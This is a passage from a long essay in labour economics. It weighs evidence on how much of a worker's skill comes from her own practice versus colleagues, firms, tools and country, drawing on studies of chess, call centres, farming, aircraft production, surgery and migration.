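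*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies and found that practice explained much less than this suggests.

| Field | Variance in performance that practice explained |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

Practice also explained more in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft (4%).

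Ericsson replied that Macnamara and colleagues had counted many activities that weren't deliberate practice, including group training and competitions. When he and a colleague reanalysed the studies under a stricter definition, practice explained a considerably larger share of the variance. People also misremember how much they practised, which tends to lower the estimates. But talented children may practise more because it goes well, so some of the variance credited to practice may belong to talent. Either way, the same amount of practice takes people to very different levels. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) describes one player who reached master level after about 3,000 hours and another who needed more than 23,000.

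The figure of less than 1% for professions is consistent with the tenure studies, because it measures the share of the differences between people that practice explains, not how much practice contributes to their work. Suppose every installer at a company has worked there for at least a year and has stopped improving. Extra months of experience would explain none of the variance in their output, yet each would produce about a third less without the gains of the first year.

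Deliberate practice also combines a person's own practice with inherited knowledge. A violin teacher supplies that knowledge by picking the exercises and correcting the student's bow arm, as the manager does by having the support agent diagnose old chats.

### Chess since 1890

A worker of 50 usually has more experience than one of 25, but she also went to school 25 years earlier, when people knew different things and taught them differently. Comparing the two at a single date mixes the effect of getting older with the effect of belonging to an earlier generation.

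Chess offers a way to separate them, because the rules have stayed the same and good records go back a long time. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) analysed more than 24,000 games that world champions and their opponents played over 125 years from 1890. It compared each move with the best move according to a modern chess program, so the same standard applied to a player at 20 and at 50, and to players born a century apart.

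Chess players improved quickly until their early twenties, then more slowly up to a peak at around 35, and got worse after about 45. Players born later were stronger at the same age, especially when young. Inherited knowledge could explain this, since a talented teenager in 2010 could study a century of published games and train with a program stronger than any human. But he could also find an opponent online at any hour, so he may have practised more than a teenager in 1900. The gap between generations may therefore reflect both more inherited knowledge and more practice, and we can't determine from the moves alone how much each contributed.

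Strittmatter and colleagues can follow one player for decades, but they can't separate the effects of age and generation without assuming something about changes that affected everyone at the same time. This is because a player's birth year plus his age always equals the calendar year. The players they studied were also among the best in the world, and ordinary players may age differently.

The same problem affects wage studies that compare people of different ages in one year. If younger workers started with better schooling or tools than older workers did, the comparison understates how much a worker gains from experience.

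### How much of the gain could be own practice

A tenure curve based on the same workers over time, adjusted for who quits and who gets the better shifts, gives an upper bound on how much they gained from their own practice on the job. Experienced installers produce 1.53 times as much as new ones, so without that practice they would lose at most 1 − 1/1.53, or about 35%, of their output. The bound is 39% for call-centre agents and 7% for taxi drivers.

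The true gains from individual practice are lower because the curve includes everything else that changes as a worker gains experience. Her manager coaches her, and colleagues show her how they do things. De Grip reports that new call-centre agents needed 110 hours to become proficient in teams of experienced colleagues and 161 hours in less experienced teams. He also cites an international survey in which 44% of American workers said they learned by doing every day, and 24% said they learned something new from a supervisor or co-worker every day. The survey measures how common each kind of learning is, not how much it adds, but the results suggest that few tenure curves reflect only a worker's own practice. The firm may also improve its software or procedures in the meantime, which makes every employee look more skilled. Taxi drivers probably come closest to learning only from their own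 practice because they work alone, though they can exchange tips while they queue at the airport.

The bound can fail if experienced workers get harder tasks. If a support centre sends its most difficult customers to its best agents, the number of problems those agents solve may not rise, even though they have learned a great deal. The bound can also fail if the records don't measure quality, or start only after a training course in which the workers practised.

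It also leaves out practice from before the job. An installer has used tools since childhood, and the taxi driver's 7% doesn't include the years he spent learning to drive.

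## Separating a worker's own practice from learning from colleagues

A call-centre agent who performs 64% better after a year has spent that year both practising and working among colleagues who knew more than she did. Labour economists come closest to separating practice from inherited knowledge by subtracting the part of her improvement that came from learning from those colleagues.

Economists separate what workers learn from their own practice from what they learn from colleagues by using matched employer–employee data, administrative records of where each person worked and what they earned each year. They can compare two workers who earned the same but had different colleagues, and check what each earned a few years later. If people learn from their colleagues, the worker with more skilled colleagues should later earn more, and should still earn more after moving to another employer.

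### Later pay and earlier colleagues

Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg (2021), in *Learning from Coworkers*, used German records that begin in 1999 to compare each worker's later pay with the average pay of her earlier colleagues in the same workplace and occupation. They held constant her own pay at the time, age, tenure, gender, education and occupation. A worker whose colleagues earned 10% more went on to earn about 0.7% more the next year and about 2% more after ten years.

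A worker's pay was 1.6% higher three years later when the colleagues paid more than her earned an extra 10%, but only 0.4% higher when the colleagues paid less than her did. We would expect this if people learn mostly from those who know more than they do. The link with better-paid colleagues was also much stronger for the youngest tenth of workers (3.1%) than for the oldest tenth (0.1%), who presumably had less left to learn. Managers' pay predicted a worker's later pay about as well as ordinary colleagues' pay did.

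In the best-known estimate, *Production and Learning in Teams* (Herkenhoff, Lise and colleagues, 2024) attributes two thirds of the human capital that people accumulate on the job to learning from coworkers. An earlier version of the paper (2018) used American records to follow men who worked at one firm for a year, spent at least three months out of work, and then worked at a different firm for a year. After such a gap, a man's new wage is a better guide to his skill, because he can't use his old job to bargain for higher pay as he could if he moved straight from one job to the next.

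Among men who had earned less than their average colleague, 10% higher pay for the colleagues predicted 1.5% higher pay in the next job. Among men who had earned more than their average colleague, it predicted 0.2% higher pay. In *Supplement to “Production and Learning in Teams”* (2024), which uses a larger sample, the two figures are about 1.2% and 0.3–0.5%. Those estimates change little with how long workers were unemployed or whether their old firm was growing.

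### Other explanations for the pattern

Sorting is the main threat to these comparisons. Suppose a firm full of experts hires a young support agent because its manager notices a talent that her pay doesn't yet reflect. When her pay later rises to match her talent, she looks in the records like someone who learned from experts, even if she never spoke to them.

To try to account for people whose pay was already rising quickly, Jarosch and colleagues also held constant each worker's pay over the previous five years. The link between colleagues' pay and the worker's own later pay weakened only slightly. They also looked at people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and found work elsewhere. In this group, 10% higher pay among better-paid colleagues was still associated with 1.4% higher pay for the worker three years later, though the estimate is based on only about 5,000 observations.

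The layoffs are good evidence against explanations that depend on staying at the firm. A worker who moves to a new employer would lose pay that rises with seniority by design, as well as her share of any windfall at the old firm. The layoffs are weaker evidence against sorting, because at best they make it random who leaves a firm, and workers may still have been sorted when they joined. A better test uses colleagues who die or otherwise disappear unexpectedly from the records, since nobody chose that change in the team. The results fit with learning from coworkers, but they are noisy.

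The other main threat is that people may accept lower pay for a chance to learn. Of two agents with the same skills, one might work among novices for 100 a day and the other among experts for 95, because she expects to learn from them. If both then move to ordinary jobs, the second agent's pay rises from 95 to 100 even if she has learned nothing. Someone who earns 100 among experts therefore probably already knows more than someone who earns 100 among novices, so comparing people with equal pay mixes what they learned with what they knew at the start.

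This means that neither the 1.5% nor the 1.6% directly measures how much workers learn, so both groups of economists built models of how pay and learning are related.

### A model of two-person teams

In the model that Herkenhoff and colleagues published in 2018, a firm employs at most two people, and each person is at one of seven levels of human capital. The chance that a worker moves up a level in a given month is

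a + b × (colleague's human capital − her own) if the colleague knows more, and

a − c × (her own human capital − colleague's) if the colleague knows less.

Here *a* stands for learning by doing, which continues even if a person works alone, *b* for the strength of learning from a better colleague, and *c* for the harm from working with a worse one. An unemployed person can't move up a level and may drop one.

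The estimates of b and c come from a simulated labour market in which workers look for jobs, firms poach each other's staff, and pay depends on the offers a worker has received. Herkenhoff and colleagues adjusted the model until its simulated records resembled the real ones, including the 1.5% and 0.2% from the wage comparison. They also made it match how much wages differ between firms compared with within them, a measure of how often skilled people work together. Sorting then affects the simulated wage comparison roughly as it affects the real one, so it shouldn't inflate b.

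A better colleague speeds up a worker's learning far more than a worse one slows it. A worker at the middle level gains 0.66% in human capital a year alongside an equal, 1.61% alongside someone with 15% more human capital, and 0.65% alongside someone with 15% less.

The value of *a* is based on the earnings of American men, who make about 1.9 times as much at age 54 as men aged 24 do. In the model, learning from colleagues and moving to better jobs explain part of this rise, and the rest is attributed to learning by doing. The effect of learning by doing is therefore inferred and was not observed directly.

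These estimates depend on how accurate the model is. The 2018 version predicted that people would return from unemployment on about 70% of their former pay, when the true figure was 90%. For men paid less than their colleagues, it also greatly understated how well the old wage predicts the new one. The published version fits both facts much better. However, the model allows firms at most two workers, which makes it hard to compare sorting in the model with sorting in the records. When Herkenhoff and colleagues tried correcting for this in their supplement, the estimated strength of learning from better colleagues rose from 0.020 to 0.025. The two-worker limit may therefore make coworkers look less important than they are.

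### From 24% to two thirds

To measure how much coworkers contribute, Herkenhoff and colleagues set b and c to zero and ran the model again. Everyone then learned at rate a, whoever their colleague was, and firms and workers could change whom they matched with in response. Average human capital fell by 24% and output by about 20%.

Removing learning from coworkers in the model lowers workers' average human capital by 24%, but it lowers the human capital they gain on the job by more than 60%. Suppose people starting their first job have 100 units of human capital on average. In the full model, the average across all workers is 160, so 60 of the 160 units, or 38%, come from working life. Without learning from coworkers, the average is about 122, so workers gain only 22 units on the job instead of 60.

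- The 38 lost units are 24% of all human capital (38/160).
- They are 63% of the human capital gained on the job (38/60).

Herkenhoff uses both figures in Equitable Growth's *The case for more internships and apprenticeships in the United States*. He writes that learning from coworkers accounts for 24% of the country's human capital stock, that people accumulate roughly 40% of their human capital on the job, and that 60% of this comes from coworkers. The two thirds in the published paper is also a share of what people gain on the job, so it is comparable with the 63% and not with the 24%. (We can't multiply two thirds by 38% to get the published model's share of the whole stock, because the model changed between the versions.)

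The 24% is the better starting point for estimating how much of a worker's entire performance depends on her colleagues. It still leaves out a lot of inherited knowledge, because the 100 units she starts with include what she learned at school and at home. The two thirds is more useful for interpreting a tenure curve, which also begins when she starts the job.

### Comparing the estimates

Jarosch and colleagues dealt with the problem of lower pay for a chance to learn by treating it as information. If people give up pay to work with experts, the amount they give up shows what they think the learning is worth. The method has four steps:

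1. Guess how quickly people learn from colleagues who know more or less than they do.
2. Use the guess to work out how much each member of a team must know, given what everyone on the team earns.
3. Do the same for the following year, and see how each person's knowledge changed.
4. Replace the guess with a rate of learning that fits those changes, and repeat until it stops moving.

By this method, learning from coworkers makes up 4–9% of an average worker's compensation, which is her wage plus the value of what she learns from them in a year. For the least knowledgeable tenth of workers, it can be as much as 16%. The method assumes a perfectly competitive labour market, but it doesn't require assumptions about how skills combine in production. Herkenhoff and colleagues allow for bargaining but assume much more about production.

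The 4–9% is much smaller than two thirds mainly because it is a share of compensation, most of which is the worker's wage. We can get a more comparable figure from a footnote in which Jarosch and colleagues add the upward trend in knowledge that all workers share. With that included, all learning comes to about 17% of compensation. If the wage is 100, learning from coworkers is worth between 4 and 10, and all learning is worth about 20. Coworkers therefore account for roughly a fifth to a half of the value of all learning. The lower figure counts only colleagues in the same occupation, while the higher one counts everyone at the workplace.

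In *How do Workers Learn?* (2022), Ma, Nakab and Vidart model two kinds of deliberate learning. Internal learning means spending time with more skilled colleagues, and external learning means paying for training from outside the firm. In a 2024 revision, removing internal learning from the model lowers average human capital by 11%, and removing external learning lowers it by 7%. Internal learning matters most early in a career, when a worker has many colleagues who know more than she does.

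The 11% is less than half of the 24% from Herkenhoff and colleagues, although both are shares of the whole stock. One likely reason is that workers in this model can take more courses if they can't learn from colleagues, while workers in the model with two-person teams can't speed up learning by doing to make up for missing colleagues. When Ma and colleagues simulated the growth of remote work, which makes it harder to learn from colleagues, young workers switched to outside training and lost less than they would have without that option. In the 2026 version of the paper, Ma, Nakab and Vidart again find that outside training makes up for part of the loss.

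Adenbaum, Babalievsky and Jungerman (2024), in *Learning on the Job*, examined whether people learn from their colleagues or work at firms where everyone learns quickly. In their model, a worker's human capital grows at a rate that depends on her own ability to learn, on the firm, and on the gap between her and each of her colleagues. They fitted the model to French records, using neural networks to solve it because it tracks every colleague. Switching off learning from coworkers in the fitted model lowers human capital and wages by more than 25%.

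They report that switching off the other sources matters much less, but the comparison is uneven because they remove all learning from coworkers, while for ability and firms they remove only the variation, so that everyone learns at the same rate. They also find that differences in coworkers account for more than half of the variance in human capital growth, but a share of variance doesn't measure how much practice contributes.

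Destré, Lévy-Garboua and Sollogoub (2008), in *Learning from Experience or Learning from Others?*, got a smaller number because they counted only what workers learn from others at the same plant. They added this learning to the standard wage equation and estimated it on French data. On average, a worker who joins a plant can learn from the people there an amount equal to 10% of her own human capital, and she learns half of that within two years. The 10% is a limit for one plant, so someone who works at several could learn more in total.

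| Study | What it removes or measures | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2018 | Removes the effect of colleagues on learning | 24% | All human capital |
| The same | The same | Over 60% | Human capital gained on the job |
| Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2024 | Learning from colleagues | Two thirds | Human capital gained on the job |
| Adenbaum and colleagues | Removes learning from colleagues | Over 25% | All human capital |
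| Ma and colleagues | Removes internal learning | 11% | All human capital |
| Ma and colleagues | Removes external learning | 7% | All human capital |
| Destré and colleagues | Measures the most a worker can learn from others at one plant | 10% | The worker's own human capital on joining |
| Jarosch and colleagues | Measures the value of a year's learning from colleagues | 4–9% | A year's wage plus that value |

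The estimates differ partly because they are shares of different totals, but they still disagree after we account for this. Coworkers could account for anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds of what people learn on the job. I would give the two-thirds estimate less weight than its fame suggests, because it is the highest and depends on a model that leaves out formal training.

### An experiment on a sales floor

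All of these estimates infer skill from pay. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, instead used agents' recorded sales in an experiment at a call centre. They paired agents at random, which also rules out sorting.

Some pairs held structured meetings. Each agent filled in a worksheet about problems on her recent calls, asked her partner for advice, and wrote down what she planned to do differently. Other pairs had no meetings but could win rewards based on their joint sales, which gave each agent a reason to help her partner. The meetings raised average sales by more than 20%, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The rewards also raised sales, but the effect soon faded.

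The lasting gain suggests that the agents learned something, since enthusiasm would probably have worn off, as the effect of the rewards did. Agents with high-performing partners also gained more, as we would expect if the gains came from the partners' knowledge. Apparently these agents had seldom asked for help from nearby colleagues who could have given it, much like the quiz players who rarely copied an answer.

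The 20% is the gain from a few extra conversations, not the total contribution of colleagues, because agents without meetings could also talk to the people around them. Removing all contact between colleagues could therefore have a larger effect. Some of the gain may also have come from the worksheet each agent filled in about her own calls, which may have helped her learn from her own mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the partner's advice.

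### Farmers' own plots and their neighbours' plots

In farming, researchers can also separate practice from learning from others by counting how often a farmer has grown a crop herself and how often her neighbours have. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, studied Indian farmers who were starting to plant the high-yielding seeds of the Green Revolution. These seeds produced much more than the old ones only if farmers used the right amounts of inputs such as fertiliser, and at first nobody in the village knew those amounts.

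In their model, a farmer loses profit in proportion to the square of her error, so being twice as far from the right amount costs four times as much. Each planting, whether on her own land or a neighbour's, gives her some information about the right amount. Leaving out random variation that no farmer can avoid, her expected loss is

1 / (p + q × own plantings + r × neighbours' plantings)

where p measures what she knew at the start, q how much she learns from one of her own plantings, and r how much she learns from one of her neighbours'.

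Foster and Rosenzweig found that farmers' own experience and their neighbours' experience both made the new seeds more profitable. They also found that farmers planted less of the new seed than would have been best for the village, because each farmer ignored what her neighbours could learn from her fields.

In the formula, a farmer's own practice and what she learns from neighbours can largely replace each other, whereas the invented support agent's practice was worth far more once she had inherited knowledge. Suppose p and q are 1 and r is 0.5. A farmer with no information loses 1 unit of profit. Three plantings of her own reduce the loss to 1/4, and so do six plantings by her neighbours. With both, the loss is 1/7. Total learning has saved her 6/7 of a unit, but removing either source costs her only 3/28, a removal share of 12.5% for each. The shares sum to just 25% because either source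 alone would provide most of the saving.

Whether practice and inherited knowledge reinforce or replace each other depends on what people are learning. If they are learning a single number, such as the right amount of fertiliser, it hardly matters who ran the trial. A skill such as diagnosing faults is probably different, because hearing about someone else's diagnosis doesn't enable a worker to make her own.

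Neighbours in a village share soil, weather and prices, so they may change their methods at the same time without learning from each other. Conley and Udry (2010), in *Learning about a New Technology*, dealt with this problem by asking farmers in Ghana whom they got advice from. Many of the farmers had recently begun to grow pineapples for export and were unsure how much fertiliser to use. When a farmer's contact did surprisingly well, the farmer tended to move towards the amount of fertiliser that contact had used. Farmers who were new to pineapples reacted most. The same test found no learning from contacts for maize and cassava, which local farmers had grown for generations, so shared weather probably doesn't explain the pineapple result.

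The farming studies come closer than the wage studies to measuring practice directly, because they record each farmer's own plantings, while the wage studies infer practice by subtraction. But the farming studies concern a new technology, when nobody has much know-how to pass on. They can't show how much of a farmer's skill with a familiar crop comes from practice, because she inherited most of what she knows about it long before anyone could have surveyed her.

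### What is left after subtracting colleagues

If coworkers account for two thirds of what people learn on the job, the remaining third includes more than a worker's own practice. Herkenhoff and colleagues label it learning by doing, a term that usually covers other things as well.

Some of what Jarosch and colleagues count as learning by doing is still learning from coworkers. In their model, a worker learns nothing extra from someone who knows as much as she does, so anything that equals teach each other counts as learning by doing. But coworkers with equal pay often know different things. One may understand payroll and another tax, and each can teach the other a lot. Jarosch and colleagues acknowledge that the trend they leave out could also include some learning from coworkers.

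The remainder also includes knowledge from other sources, such as manuals, courses, and better phrasing picked up from an AI assistant. Ma and colleagues' 7% for external learning suggests that courses by themselves matter. Their model also includes learning by doing, but they hardly examine it in the data because it costs nothing and is often indistinguishable from work. Their results therefore don't include a direct estimate of practice either.

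The share credited to coworkers also includes some of the worker's own practice. A colleague may tell an agent to ask first about recent software updates, but the agent still has to learn from her own chats which updates matter. In the wage records, the whole gain appears to come from the colleague, because an agent without such a colleague wouldn't have made it.

Even if the remainder were pure practice, it would show what practice achieves without better colleagues, and not what workers would lose without practice. Take the call-centre agent whose performance rises from 100 to 164 in a year, and suppose that two thirds of the gain would disappear without her colleagues. She would then reach about 121. How much she would lose without practice depends on what her colleagues could teach her if she never practised:

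- If the two sources simply add up, she would reach 143 without practice, a loss of 13%.
- If advice is useless to someone who never practises, she would stay at 100, a loss of 39%.
- If advice and practice can replace each other, as in the farming model, she would lose less than 13%.

This is only an illustration, because the two-thirds figure covers whole careers, not the first year in a call centre. Herkenhoff and colleagues (2018) never run their model without learning by doing, so we don't know which case fits it. The loss could be large, because the skilled colleagues in the model also learned partly by doing and would otherwise have less to teach.

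## Separating the worker from the firm, the tools and the country

When an experienced support agent resigns, she leaves behind the chat software, documentation and routing rule that helped her solve problems. In tenure curves and wage records, the contribution of these aids usually appears as part of hers. To separate a worker's contribution from that of her setting, researchers look for cases where only one changes. Either a new worker takes over the same job in the same place, or the same worker moves to another employer or country.

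Suppose the agent solves 60 problems a week before she changes firms. If her replacement soon solves 50 with the same tools, the old firm has lost 17% of her output. If she solves 30 a week at the new firm, her own output has fallen by 50%. Both figures can be right because they measure the effects of different changes, replacing the worker and changing her firm. They needn't sum to 100%, and neither do the removal shares of practice and inherited knowledge.

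### A new shift at a car plant

Jovanovic notes that learning curves show gains ranging from a few percentage points in some individual activities to tenfold in group activities such as assembling airframes. He adds that much of what looks like learning by doing results from costly investment when a firm introduces a new product. The firm trains its workforce, assigns extra engineers and gets new equipment running, and the effects last for years.

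Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a large carmaker's assembly plant to find out whether such learning stays with the workers or becomes part of the plant. Defects per car fell by roughly 70% in the first two months of production. The plant began with one shift and added a second some weeks later. The second shift's workers had little experience of building the new cars, but they started with about as few defects as the first shift had by then. If the improvement had depended on the first shift's own skills and knowledge, defects should have jumped back up when the second shift started.

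Levitt and colleagues conclude that the plant's workers didn't retain most of the knowledge, although much of the learning passed through them. The plant had a system for recording and correcting problems. For example, a worker might report that a door panel keeps sitting crooked, and an engineer might adjust the fixture that holds it. Someone on the second shift then fits the panel correctly the first time and may never hear that there was a problem. That worker inherits, through a tool, a fix that came from the first worker's practice.

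This is close to the thought experiment of replacing every agent on Monday with someone fresh from training, and the replacement had little effect on defects. But the newcomers presumably already knew how to assemble cars, so the comparison covers only what people learned about the new car model. It also measures only defects, and a new shift could match the old one on those while needing more effort or supervision.

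A support centre could run the same check on its tenure curve by comparing this year's new agents with last year's. Suppose last year's new agents started at 100 and now perform at 164, while this year's start at 130 because the documentation and software have improved. The firm then accounts for 30 of the 64 points, provided the two groups are otherwise alike and the improvements help experienced agents by the same number of points. The other 34 points come from practice and from colleagues. Losing those 34 points would reduce an experienced agent's performance by 21%, compared with 39% if all 64 points were attributed to experience, as in the unadjusted curve.

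### Aircraft that became harder to build

Slow years seem to have mattered a great deal in the case Benkard studied in *Learning and Forgetting*, which suggests that the firm's equipment and procedures didn't hold all of its know-how. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and recorded the labour hours for each. At first the hours followed an ordinary learning curve, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours rose for years.

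A strike in late 1977 can't explain this, since the hours reached their second peak more than two years after it ended. Nor does it look as if Lockheed was paying idle workers during a slump, because the hours were high when output was high. Benkard argues that the firm was losing experience. In his model, experience fades a little each month, and each finished plane adds to it:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

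A firm keeps 96% of its experience from one month to the next, so 61% of what it has in January is left a year later (0.96^12 = 0.61). Labour hours per plane are proportional to experience^(−0.63), so a year without production would raise the hours for the next plane by about 36%. At a steady 20 planes a year, the stock of experience stops growing at about 42 planes' worth.

Lockheed also introduced a shorter version of the plane, the L-1011-500, in the late 1970s. Benkard estimates that about 70% of the experience with one version counted towards the other, so the first -500 needed about 25% more labour than another plane of the old version would have, even though the two were similar and built on the same production line. Leaving the new version out of the model makes experience appear to fade faster, because too much of the rise in hours is then attributed to forgetting.

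Benkard thinks the workers held most of this experience. Building an airliner takes a lot of manual work, and people may spend up to four weeks on a single assembly. Industry executives told him that costs fell because the workforce became experienced. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and it often couldn't rehire the workers it laid off. It also lost experience through its union contract, which let a worker with enough seniority claim a job that opened up. Someone else then claimed the job she had left, and a single opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

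But his data cover planes and hours, and don't show which workers left or what each could do. He says he can't tell how much of the forgetting happened in individuals. The firm could have become slower without any worker forgetting anything, if workers who had mastered one task then had to learn another.

Where know-how ends up may depend on the work and on what managers do, which would explain the difference between the two plants. Benkard expects learning in industries such as semiconductors to come mainly from engineers who fine-tune the process, and learning in aircraft and shipbuilding to come mainly from workers who repeat their tasks. Aircraft makers also avoid changing a process once production has started, for fear of upsetting workers' routines. A car plant that redesigns its fixtures every week builds much of what its workers learn into them. A firm that leaves its process alone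 has fewer ways to store what workers learn, so it loses more of that know-how when they leave.

### Cranes and cracked hulls

Shipbuilding is a good place to check whether forgetting is common. During the Second World War, American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, and the labour needed for each fell so quickly that economists use them as a textbook example of learning by doing. Earlier researchers had estimated that the yards also forgot quickly. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used primary sources from the National Archives and found much less forgetting, and possibly none. Thompson's data let him allow for changes in the mix of ships, which can look like forgetting when a yard has only started on a different product.

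The learning was also smaller than it looked. An earlier paper on the same yards, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), added new data on investment in equipment. The yards had kept investing while they built, so cumulative output and capital rose together, and leaving out capital meant that its effect was mistaken for the effect of experience. Including capital changed the estimated rate of learning. Part of the productivity gain also came at the expense of quality. Some Liberty ships developed cracks in their hulls, and a yard that welds faster but less carefully will appear to have learned if the records count only hours.

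### Surgeons with several hospitals

Some heart surgeons are freelancers who operate at more than one hospital in the same few months, so researchers can compare one person's performance in different settings without waiting for him to change jobs. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, analysed deaths after bypass operations in Pennsylvania, adjusting for how ill the patients were. When a surgeon had recently operated more often at a particular hospital, a smaller share of his patients there died. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

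Much of what a surgeon gains from another month of operations is apparently familiarity with a particular hospital, such as how its intensive-care nurses work or what its anaesthetists need to know. If practice improved only his hands and judgement, it wouldn't matter where he got it. The result concerns only what recent operations add to years of training, and he presumably keeps the benefit of that training when he changes hospitals. Patients and referring doctors may also prefer the hospital where he does best, in which case his good results there would be a cause of his high volume as well as an effect.

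Chen (2020), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used American Medicare claims for two heart procedures to measure how often the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the physicians who cared for the patient during the hospital stay. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience lowered deaths within 30 days by 10–13%, so a death rate of 5%, for instance, would fall to about 4.4%. Patients whose doctors had worked together more also used fewer medical resources, so their better survival didn't simply come from more treatment.

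Shared experience of this kind is hard to classify. The doctors acquired it partly through their own trial and error, so it counts as practice. But it is useful only with those particular colleagues, so it loses its value when the team breaks up, even if every member stays in the profession. In a test that moves one worker at a time, it shows up as part of the setting.

Firms also affect how fast people learn, and workers keep what they learn this way when they leave. Gregory included this in her model of German careers. In each period, the logarithm of a worker's human capital grows by

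(a + q) × d

where a is the worker's own ability to learn, q is the firm's learning environment, and d is a factor that falls with age. When she removes the worker's part from the model, about 58% of the human capital remains, and she describes this as the part that workers acquire through firms. The removal share of the worker's part is therefore about 42%. It would probably be larger if workers in the simulation couldn't respond, but they can, and they respond by seeking out the firms where people learn most.

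The 58% and the 42% may each combine practice with teaching, so neither can be read as the share due to practice. Gregory's estimates of q are higher at firms with certain kinds of training and apprenticeship programmes, which suggests that some of the 58% is teaching. A firm might also have a high q because it gives young workers difficult problems and quick feedback, in which case they are learning from their own practice. A person may learn quickly by listening well, so the 42% can't be attributed to trial and error alone.

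### Wage gains at migration

Moving someone to another country changes almost everything about her setting at once. Economists use such moves in development accounting, which tries to divide the income gap between rich and poor countries into its causes. The simplest version writes output per worker as

y = z × h

where h is the average worker's human capital and z is everything else about the country. A migrant takes her own human capital with her, so if pay reflects output, the ratio of her new wage to her old one shows how much z differs between the two countries.

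Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett compared immigrants in the United States with workers of the same age, sex and schooling who had stayed in the immigrants' home countries. In a 2008 version of *The Place Premium*, they estimated that an equally productive Bolivian man would earn 2.7 times as much in the United States, after adjusting for the cost of living and the possibility that migrants are unusually able. Bolivia was the median country, and the figure for Nigeria was 8.4. In the version published in 2019, they calculated that barriers to migration cost low-skilled men from 42 countries an average of at least $13,700 each per year.

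We can convert the Bolivian's gain into shares by assuming, as a round figure, that output per worker is ten times as high in the United States as in Bolivia.

- Moving multiplies his wage by 2.7, so place accounts for ln(2.7)/ln(10), or 43% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.
- The remaining factor is 10/2.7, or about 3.7. It represents the difference in human capital between the average American and the average Bolivian, and accounts for the other 57%.

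If the gap in output were sevenfold, the place share would be 51%. Going home would cut his wage from 2.7 to 1, a loss of 63% rather than 43%.

*Human Capital and Development Accounting* (Hendricks and Schoellman, 2018) compares what the same immigrants earned before and after they moved to the United States. People from poor countries typically earned two to three times as much after the move. The gap in output per worker between those countries and the United States is much larger, and Hendricks and Schoellman attribute about 40% of it to the country where people work and about 60% to human capital. Earlier studies that measured human capital mainly by years of schooling had usually found that it explained a much smaller share.

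Researchers who follow the same people as they migrate don't have to guess what a migrant would have earned at home. But a Bolivian accountant who drives a taxi in Chicago isn't using most of her human capital, so her wage gain understates how much a country's setting adds for someone who can work in her own occupation. People who expect to gain a lot are also more likely to migrate, which pushes the estimate up.

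### What place and person contain

"Place" includes inherited knowledge, such as skilled colleagues and well-run firms, but it also includes much else. A Bolivian builder who moves to Texas gets a nail gun and a truck, and his employer can rely on the electricity supply and the courts. He may also earn more because prices are higher. A barber cuts hair no faster in Chicago than in La Paz, but a haircut costs more in Chicago because customers are richer and other employers compete for the barber's time.

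Workers can use a firm's tools and procedures without living in the firm's country. Most of the customer support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied live in the Philippines but use an American firm's software, documentation and procedures. An agent who moved from Manila to Ohio and kept the same job would have nearly the same tools. Her wage might rise several times over while her output hardly changed, and an economist who saw only the wages would wrongly conclude that the move had made her far more productive.

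The person's share is just as mixed. It includes her health, her language, what her parents taught her and her schooling, and much of this is inherited knowledge. It also includes practice on the job, though that probably isn't most of it. Lagakos, Moll and colleagues (2018), in *Life Cycle Wage Growth across Countries*, found that wages rise about twice as steeply with experience in rich countries as in poor ones. In the invented earnings function used earlier, twenty years of experience added 0.52 to the logarithm of a wage. If the same twenty years add only 0.26 in Bolivia, the difference of 0.26 is 11% of a tenfold wage gap, which is 2.303 in logarithms. Even that 11% includes learning from colleagues, and workers in rich countries may gain more from each year because their firms give them more to learn.

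The 57% is a share of the differences between countries, so it also leaves out anything that workers in both countries know, such as how to count.

### When the people leave and the papers stay

Inherited knowledge can be held in books, equipment or people. If written records held most of it, a firm that lost its whole workforce could start again from its files. Sociologists of science have studied a few attempts to do something similar.

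In the early 1970s, Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had recently announced. The physicists understood the theory and had published articles to work from. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that no laboratory succeeded with written sources alone. Every laboratory that got a laser working had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and talking to a go-between who had only read about it didn't help. Written sources could easily leave out details that mattered, such as the length of certain electrical leads, which could decide whether the laser worked but isn't shown on a circuit diagram.

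Contact wasn't enough either, since some laboratories had it and still failed. The builders needed both other people's know-how and many attempts of their own, but we can't tell from Collins's observations how much each contributed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that design depends on judgement that people acquire over years by working with experienced designers and comparing their predictions with test explosions. If a generation passed without anyone doing this, they suggested, nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, much as the Tasmanians are supposed to have lost some of their tools. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and that Britain had scientists who had worked on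 it at Los Alamos, yet both countries took longer to build a bomb than the original American project had.

This is weaker evidence than the laser case. Both countries had less money, and the Soviet Union at first had very little uranium, so they might have been slower even with perfect instructions. Both also built working bombs in the end, so a written description may save a lot of work even if a lot remains to be done.

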